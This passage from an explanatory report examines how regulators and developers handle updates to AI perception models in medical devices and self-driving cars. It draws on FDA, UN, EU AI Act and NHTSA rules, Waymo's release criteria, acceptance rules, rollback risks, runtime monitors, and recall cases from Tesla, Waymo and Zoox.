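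The law also limits gradual decline over a series of updates. In a later 510(k), a manufacturer can compare its device only with the version the FDA authorised, not with a version since changed under a plan. But small losses can still add up within a plan unless the protocol also requires comparing every version with the authorised one.

The UK handles planned changes to medical devices more like type approval. Manufacturers must assess each update before deploying it. According to the NHS, they cannot deploy a significant planned change until the approved body, an independent organisation that oversees the device, has ratified it.

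The certificate under UN Regulation 156 also gives approval in advance, but it covers a company's procedures for updates in general. A change control plan names the changes and sets limits for their results, so it gives the regulator more influence over each new model.

### Self-certification and recall in the US

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards and can buy and test vehicles, but it does not approve them before sale. States can add their own rules for driverless operation; California, for example, requires permits.

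No federal standard sets a general performance level for an automated vehicle's perception, but Standard No. 127, issued in 2024, covers automatic emergency braking and includes tests with pedestrian mannequins in daylight and darkness. As issued, it applies to new cars from September 2029. A manufacturer that fits these cars with a new detector judges for itself whether they still comply.

A manufacturer must recall a vehicle that does not meet a safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the problem free of charge. It has to report to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that such a defect exists. If the manufacturer disagrees that a recall is needed, NHTSA can investigate and order one.

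Sending a new detector over the air to fix a safety defect is a recall remedy, with the same duties to report and notify as a workshop repair, while a detector that only improves comfort is an ordinary update. A defect can lie in a vehicle's performance, so a detector that misses too many pedestrians may require a recall even if the car meets every federal standard.

In June 2026, a UN committee established a global technical regulation on automated driving, written for countries with different systems of certification. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from a US law firm, explains that the regulation relies on a safety case and does not prescribe a single performance measure. In January, the US representative had said that the US intended to publish the draft for public comment. The regulation is not US law. A country that votes for a global technical regulation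 has to put it through its own rule-making process but may decide not to adopt it. Adopting this one would not require the US to give up self-certification.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets these requirements, before selling it. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change made after the system enters the market that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

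If the provider of the lung detector planned for retraining on new scanners and documented the limits in the original assessment, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. An unplanned switch to a new network design might be one if it affects the detector's accuracy or robustness. Using the detector on children when the assessment covered only adults would change its intended purpose. Assessing planned changes in advance resembles the FDA's approach, though the Act does not require the same three-part plan.

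A customer can also take on the provider's duties, for example if a hospital fine-tunes a purchased detector on its own scans and the change is substantial.

The Act does not reach all perception systems in the same way. The table follows the text adopted in 2024.

| Perception system | How the AI Act applies |
|---|---|
| Medical image detector that needs an outside assessment under device law | high-risk duties apply directly |
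| Roadside cameras that act as a safety component in managing road traffic | high-risk duties can apply directly |
| Detectors in cars, trains and aircraft | separate vehicle, rail or aviation law applies, and future rules under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account |

Regulation 156 and the vehicle's type approval therefore determine whether a new model for a car's pedestrian detector needs approval, regardless of whether the change is a "substantial modification".

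Amendments in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as road traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market on these dates are generally exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Replacing the model in an older device could therefore bring the device under the Act for the first time.

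### The dispute over speed

The argument against requiring approval for each update is that a repair may be ready long before an authority approves it. Nolte and colleagues note that type approval has a reputation for potentially slowing innovation, and that having to write rules first can put a market at a disadvantage to the US. Writing the rules is slow. Sidley reports that the global technical regulation took about ten years, and the EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles still applies to driverless transport. But these delays affect new technology, and do not show how long a safety repair has to wait. Regulation 156 also lets manufacturers immediately release fixes that do not affect type approval.

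A current dispute over Regulation 157 is more directly about delay. Under one proposal, authorities in other countries where a system will operate would receive at least 30 days' notice before it is approved. Manufacturers would also have to supply information when they apply for an extension. GlobalAutoRegs reports that OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, oppose mandatory advance notice but would share safety documents during the approval process.

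Whether a 30-day delay does more harm than good depends on the fault and on what the review finds. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day, and a known fault in its detector injures someone every two million miles. Waiting 30 days for the repaired model leads to 15 injuries. Now suppose one update in ten contains a new fault that injures two people a day and takes 60 days to find and remove. Without a review, each update causes 12 injuries on average, so even a review that caught every new fault would prevent fewer injuries than the delay caused. If the new faults took 90 days to find and remove, the average would be 18 and a perfect review would be worthwhile, but a review that caught only half of them would prevent just nine injuries.

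The manufacturer can change this result by restricting the vehicles during the review. If the known fault occurs only at night and the fleet stops driving at night, the wait reduces service instead of causing injuries. This is practical for a robotaxi company, but harder for a carmaker whose customers rely on automatic braking after dark.

Supporters of approval can point to evidence that developers misjudge small changes. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, changing only the random starting weights disrupted the driving policy, and a manufacturer could easily have classed that update as minor. The NTSB's criticism of Uber's risk assessment after the Tempe crash also shows the danger of relying on a developer's own judgement, although the car was a test vehicle, not an approved product.

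Another problem with relying on recall is that a regression can take a long time to show up in injuries. If the new model raises the rate from two to three injuries per ten million miles, the fleet in the example will have about nine injuries a month instead of six. But with the old model, nine or more would occur by chance in about 15% of months. The manufacturer may therefore need several months of data to be confident that the rate has risen, and people are exposed to the worse model in the meantime.

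Approving a plan avoids a wait for each repair, but the regulator has to choose the tests before anyone knows how the new model will fail. A plan that checked only overall sensitivity would have passed the pedestrian detector that got worse at night. Plans therefore work best for narrow, repeated changes, such as supporting another scanner, where earlier versions have shown which slices to test. For a new sensor or network design, the regulator has much less basis for choosing tests in advance and more reason to examine the finished model.

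## The decision to release and the record after release

A developer with all the test results still has to decide whether to release the new model, and the results may conflict. In the example with 10,000 pedestrian encounters, the new detector misses 20 fewer people overall but 15 more at night. Companies make most of these decisions themselves, using their own rules.

### How Waymo decides

Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for the public, that it reviews its driving system before deploying safety-relevant software updates, entering a new area or introducing a new vehicle. It also claims that no other developer has published as much detail about its safety process.

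Waymo described its basic release procedure in 2020. Before a launch, it sets performance criteria, mostly event rates, and gives the most weight to severe events. Managers then judge all the results together and delay the launch if they find a critical problem. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo now uses.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
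|---|---|
| System safety | whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and verified the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | how easily an attacker could exploit known weaknesses, and how serious the result would be |
| Verification and validation | the risk from requirements that have not passed their tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
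| Predicted collision risk | collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | how often and for how long the car stops wrongly, drives too slowly or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | scores in scenario tests, and rates of violations or compliance |
| Vulnerable road users | behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using events from all the criteria |
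| High severity | coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | whether engineers have dealt with all bugs in scope, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | remaining risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | how well the company finds and handles new risks in the operating fleet |

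None of the twelve criteria measures the detector by itself. If a new detector were worse at detecting pedestrians at night, the problem would have to show up in predicted collisions, collision avoidance tests, or the review of events with vulnerable road users. Predicted collision risk is the only criterion whose definition includes a comparison with earlier releases. That comparison uses collision rates, so an improvement during the day could hide a decline at night unless analysts compare day and night separately.

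At Waymo, each criterion has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board, a group of executives, approves the targets and the release. The board has no formula for combining the results of the twelve criteria. A single failed criterion rarely decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments. A separate team writes the safety case and challenges its claims, but the team also works for Waymo.

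### What outsiders can check

Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Waymo had earlier published one threshold. In its collision avoidance tests, the software had to do at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver in every group of scenarios. The 2025 paper says that the minimum score varies between groups but does not give the scores, and the scenarios are proprietary.

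After a release, outsiders can follow crash reports, traffic citations, recalls and Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers, but they cannot tell whether a particular release met its targets, how many criteria it failed or whether the targets have become easier. Waymo could give a regulator the predicted collision rate for each release before launch, and the regulator could then compare that prediction with the rate on the road. This would allow a partial check without revealing Waymo's scenarios.

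### Two rules for accepting a new model

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe two common ways to set an acceptable level of risk. One is GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a rule from the railways that ISO 21448 also allows. The other is positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to have a lower risk of injury and death than a modern vehicle driven by a person.

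BMW used a positive risk balance for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* writes the rule as

k × λ_system < λ_human

where λ is the number of injuries per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The system has to meet this limit for all injuries, for severe and fatal injuries, and for deaths, so fewer slight injuries cannot make up for more deaths. In the paper's illustration, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to cause fewer than 75 severe or fatal injuries in the same time. The count leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

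The new pedestrian detector passes under GAMAB because it has 480 misses in the test and the old one has 500, but this result depends on how much the fleet drives at night. The new model's miss rate is 0.39 percentage points lower by day and 1.5 points higher at night. Night encounters make up 10% of the test, and if they made up more than about 21% of encounters in real driving, the new model would miss more people overall. Comparing totals also assumes that all misses are equally harmful. If a miss at night is more than 2.3 times as likely to injure someone as a miss by day, the 15 extra misses at night add more expected injuries than the new model prevents by avoiding 35 misses by day.

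To apply a positive risk balance, the developer has to convert misses into injuries. Suppose one miss in 10,000 injures someone. The old model then causes 5.0 injuries per million encounters and the new one 4.8. If human drivers cause 10 and the required safety factor is just above 1, both models pass. A model that missed 900 of the 10,000 pedestrians, nearly twice as many as the old one, would also pass.

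A developer can meet a positive risk balance requirement while replacing a good model with a worse one. GAMAB rules this out, but it allows a new model that is only slightly better than a dangerous old one. A developer can require both, much as Waymo compares its predicted collision risk with that of both human drivers and earlier releases.

A developer who applies both rules only to the totals will still accept the loss at night. A separate human benchmark for night may not help, because the new model can be worse than the old one in the dark and still do better than people. The developer needs to compare the two models at night.

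However, such a comparison can block a model that would prevent more injuries in total. Favarò and colleagues say that it is necessary to consider both overall statistics and behaviour in individual situations. But the two conflict in this example, and Waymo's criteria do not formally prioritise either. The developer should decide in advance which losses it will not accept in exchange for gains elsewhere.

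### Options for the detector that is worse at night

The developer has more choices than releasing the new model everywhere or not at all.

| Option | Misses in the 10,000 encounters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 500 | 35 more misses by day than with the new model |
| Release the new model everywhere | 480 | 15 more misses at night than with the old model |
| Release the new model and stop driving at night | daytime misses only | no service for 1,000 of the encounters |
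| Use the new model by day and the old one at night | 465 | two models to maintain, and a switch between them to validate |

Keeping the old model is reasonable if the developer expects to repair the new one soon. The longer the repair takes, the more pedestrians the old model misses in daylight.

Stopping service at night, an option that mainly suits robotaxi companies, can make the acceptance rule stricter. According to BMW's framework, human drivers may have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions, which would lower the accident rate the system has to beat. Many passengers will also still travel at night, in cars with human drivers.

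Using each model where it does better gives the fewest misses of the three options that keep the car in service at night. The car has to store both networks but normally runs only one, so the computing load hardly changes. The difficulty is in switching between them. A rule based on the time of sunset would use the daytime model in a dark tunnel, while one based on brightness might switch back and forth under street lamps. If the car switches while a pedestrian is in view, the tracker may lose her or treat her as a new object. Running both networks for a few seconds around each switch would reduce this risk, if the car's computer has enough capacity. The car also has to change the score thresholds whenever it changes models.

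The developer also needs new recordings to test this option, because the figure of 465 comes from the same encounters that suggested the split and is probably too optimistic. If the advantage at night also appears in the new recordings and the switch passes its own tests, this option is the best choice for a car that can store both networks. Braking whenever either model reports a pedestrian would reduce the misses further, to 440, but would require running both networks all the time and cause more false braking.

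### Staged release

Waymo decides how to release software as well as whether to release it. The Safety Board can exclude a new condition such as dense fog from the ODD, limit the fleet's total mileage, divide that mileage among cities and introduce the software to a few cars at a time. Favarò and colleagues explain that limiting mileage exposes fewer people if the predictions turn out to be wrong. Engineers watch the first cars more closely, and staff on call day and night can stop all or part of the fleet.

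A small first stage can reveal gross faults quickly but not rare ones. Suppose 50 cars each meet 20 pedestrians a night, and across the fleet the new detector misses 15 more people a night than the old one would. If one miss in 10,000 injures someone, the new detector causes one additional injury in almost two years. The developer therefore has to look for signs that are more frequent than injuries, such as late braking or pedestrians who appear on the car's object list only at close range.

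These signs also vary with weather, traffic and season, so comparing them with last month's figures could mislead. A better method is to assign the new model to cars at random and compare those cars with ones running the old model in the same city on the same nights.

### Updates that introduced faults

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) documents a release that Tesla withdrew within a day. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to drivers in its limited test programme for automated driving. The next morning, drivers began to report that their cars were giving collision warnings and braking for no reason. Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. For cars that had, Tesla restored earlier software, switched off the collision warning and emergency braking, or did both. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or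 injuries.

Tesla attributed the neural networks' wrong output to disrupted communication between two computer chips rather than to a new model. The update caused the disruption when the car woke from a mode in which one of the chips sleeps. The video networks on that chip then ran less consistently, and the system calculated negative speeds for other vehicles. Testing the networks on recorded images would probably not have revealed the fault, because it depended on the car's own computer and on how the car had started.

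Tesla also gave an unusually clear account of how it tested the repair. By the evening of 24 October, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. They tried overnight to reproduce it with the corrected software and could not. Tesla released the new version the next morning and switched the safety functions back on in cars that had installed it. The overnight test is good evidence that the repair removed the known fault, but one night is too short to look for rare new ones.

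Waymo's school bus recall shows how an update can disrupt an existing function. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, were wrongly classified as blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

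The fault was in prediction, not detection, but a new detector could cause the same kind of problem by changing the information that an old rule receives. The gradual rollout did not expose the fault. Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, before the first known incident on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and Waymo installed a correction in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

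Waymo wrote that it had validated the remedy successfully, but did not describe the tests. Austin school district officials counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

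An update can also introduce a hazard through a deliberate design choice. Tesla added a "rolling stop" function for test drivers in an October 2020 release and decided to disable it in January 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. The function worked as designed, so comparing the detections of two models would not have revealed a fault.

None of these recalls shows that replacing a detector's weights made it miss objects it had previously found. This is only weak evidence that such regressions are rare on the road, because manufacturers often give little detail about causes.

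### What makes a rollback unsafe

Going back to the old model seems safe because it has already driven many miles. But it drove them with particular software, hardware and operating conditions, and any of these may have changed since. A rollback can be dangerous for several reasons:

- **Other software now expects the new model.** The tracker may use the new model's score scale, or the developer may have retrained the driving policy on its output.
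- **The car has a new camera or computer.** The old network may perform worse with the new images or run too slowly.
- **The ODD is wider.** A network validated in dry suburbs may now have to drive in fog or in a city centre.
- **The update repaired something.** The old model brings back the faults that the new one removed, including security weaknesses.
- **The car changes software during a journey.** It could lose its object list while a pedestrian is in front of it.

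The developer should store and test the previous release as a complete set, including the tracker, thresholds and maps. Before each launch, it can install the new set on test cars, switch back to the old one and repeat the most important tests. Whenever the developer restores the old software, it must also restore the old operating limits.

An alternative is to switch off the function. When Tesla disabled emergency braking, its cars no longer braked unnecessarily, but they also lost a protection against real collisions. Disabling a function like this is easier to justify when an attentive driver is in control than in a robotaxi, which has to stop driving if it cannot brake reliably.

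A rollback also helps only if an earlier version lacked the fault.

### Monitors that watch the detector

A runtime monitor checks the detector while the car is driving and triggers a response if something seems wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main types. Some look for unusual images or unusual activity inside the network. Others look for implausible output, such as an object that keeps disappearing and reappearing in successive frames. A monitor can also compare the detections with data from a lidar or a second camera.

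Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many of the detector's actual errors it finds. Many monitors instead look for inputs that differ from the training data. The paper argues that this is the wrong target, because a detector can handle some unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. Methods that use only the network's confidence scores tend to find fewer of the detector's errors.

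Researchers often report how many bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones. In a car that processes ten frames a second, rejecting 5% of good frames causes a false alarm every two seconds on average. The monitor would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which delays its response to a real fault.

The response to a monitor's alarm can be dangerous too. Handing control to a human driver is hazardous if the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking may not be safe on a motorway. Some monitors instead remove the effect of fog from the image, switch to a backup sensor or use a broader class, such as "vehicle" when the network can't tell whether an object is a car or a truck. Ferreira and colleagues consider safe responses a neglected problem, since most studies stop once the monitor has raised an alarm.

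Replacing the detector can invalidate its monitor. A monitor that reads the old network's internal values has to be refitted to the new network. A monitor that compares the detector's output with lidar can stay, but the developer has to measure again how many errors it catches. It might have caught most of the old model's daytime misses but catch few of the new model's nighttime misses, for example if those are distant people whom the lidar also struggles to detect.

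### The recalls of 2026

Three recalls in 2026 concerned conditions that robotaxis had handled badly on the road.

| | Waymo, flooded roads | Waymo, freeway construction zones | Zoox, heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 105 |
| Incidents in the report | 1, on 20 April | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | 1, on 20 June |
| Interim measure | no driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads | restrictions on freeway driving | stronger measures to keep away from active fires |
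| Software repair | in development when Waymo filed the report in May | installed 16–29 June | released 15 July |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. The perception system had worked, so better detection would not have corrected the problem. Earlier validation had not revealed that slowing down was an inadequate response on faster roads.

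Waymo applied the interim restrictions the same day, through weather controls and changes to its maps. It could not simply return to older software because the recall covered systems dating back to March 2022. The restrictions avoid the hazard only if Waymo can predict where flooding is likely, and the recall report describes no test of this. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report with the final remedy. WSOC-TV reports that another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, 16 days before the incident that led to the recall.

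The construction-zone recall involved both perception and driving decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's measures after Phoenix had evidently not covered this situation.

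The June update helped cars recognise construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo does not describe how it tested these changes. It began to return to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. The AutoSpies car news post *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* cites a later Waymo filing that lists 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving throughout the US. The Straits Times reports that Waymo then recalled its cars over the closed-lane incidents, which had caused no collisions or injuries, and that the remedy was still in development.

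A second recall in November shows why developers have to test perception on sequences of frames as well as single frames. In May, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. AutoSpies reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A car could fail this way even if its detector scored well on every frame in which the officer was visible. To test for this failure, the developer needs a sequence in which the officer disappears from view while the order to stop still applies.

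Zoox's recall is the clearest case of a perception failure among the three. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. An empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard, steered away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox reviewed its records and found no similar event. It updated the software but does not describe how it tested the update, and real smoke this dense is hard to record in quantity.

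These three recalls do not document regressions. The Zoox report covers software installed since 23 April 2026, but it contains no claim that earlier versions could detect heavy smoke. In all three reports, the manufacturer left the form's section on the cause of the defect blank. If manufacturers had to state on the form which component had changed, whether the previous release had the same fault and how they tested the repair, outsiders could identify regressions.

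Two Zoox recalls from 2025 involved perception errors. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, a nearly stationary vehicle might fail to detect a person lying right beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* lists the mislabelling of double-parked vehicles among several causes of unnecessary lane crossings near intersections. Zoox found 62 such crossings in its field data. An update in November 2025 corrected only some of the causes, and another followed six weeks later. When similar incidents have different causes, a repair can pass its tests and still leave much of the problem in place.

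### Updating the safety case

The safety case relies on predictions, which the developer has to compare with what happens on the road after release. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe in-service monitoring that continues through over-the-air updates and gives an early warning when a system responds differently from the version that passed its assessment. For this to work after a model change, the data must include which version each car was running.

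Suppose the developer uses the old pedestrian detector at night and the new one by day. The safety case then needs separate predictions for each model and for the minutes around each switch. If late braking at dusk is twice as frequent as predicted, the claim about the switch no longer holds, even if the totals for day and night still look good. The developer might switch back to the old model an hour before sunset while engineers investigate.

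An incident can disprove one claim and leave others intact. The San Antonio flood contradicted the claim that the car would respond safely to water, but not the claim that it could detect it. Engineers then have to correct the requirement, add the incident to the permanent tests and look for other hazards that the car detects but only slows down for.

The developer also needs to keep the previous release's safety case up to date for as long as a rollback is possible. If the cars encounter a new kind of road vehicle, for example, the developer should test both the old and new models on it. Otherwise, a rollback could leave cars running software with an outdated safety case.
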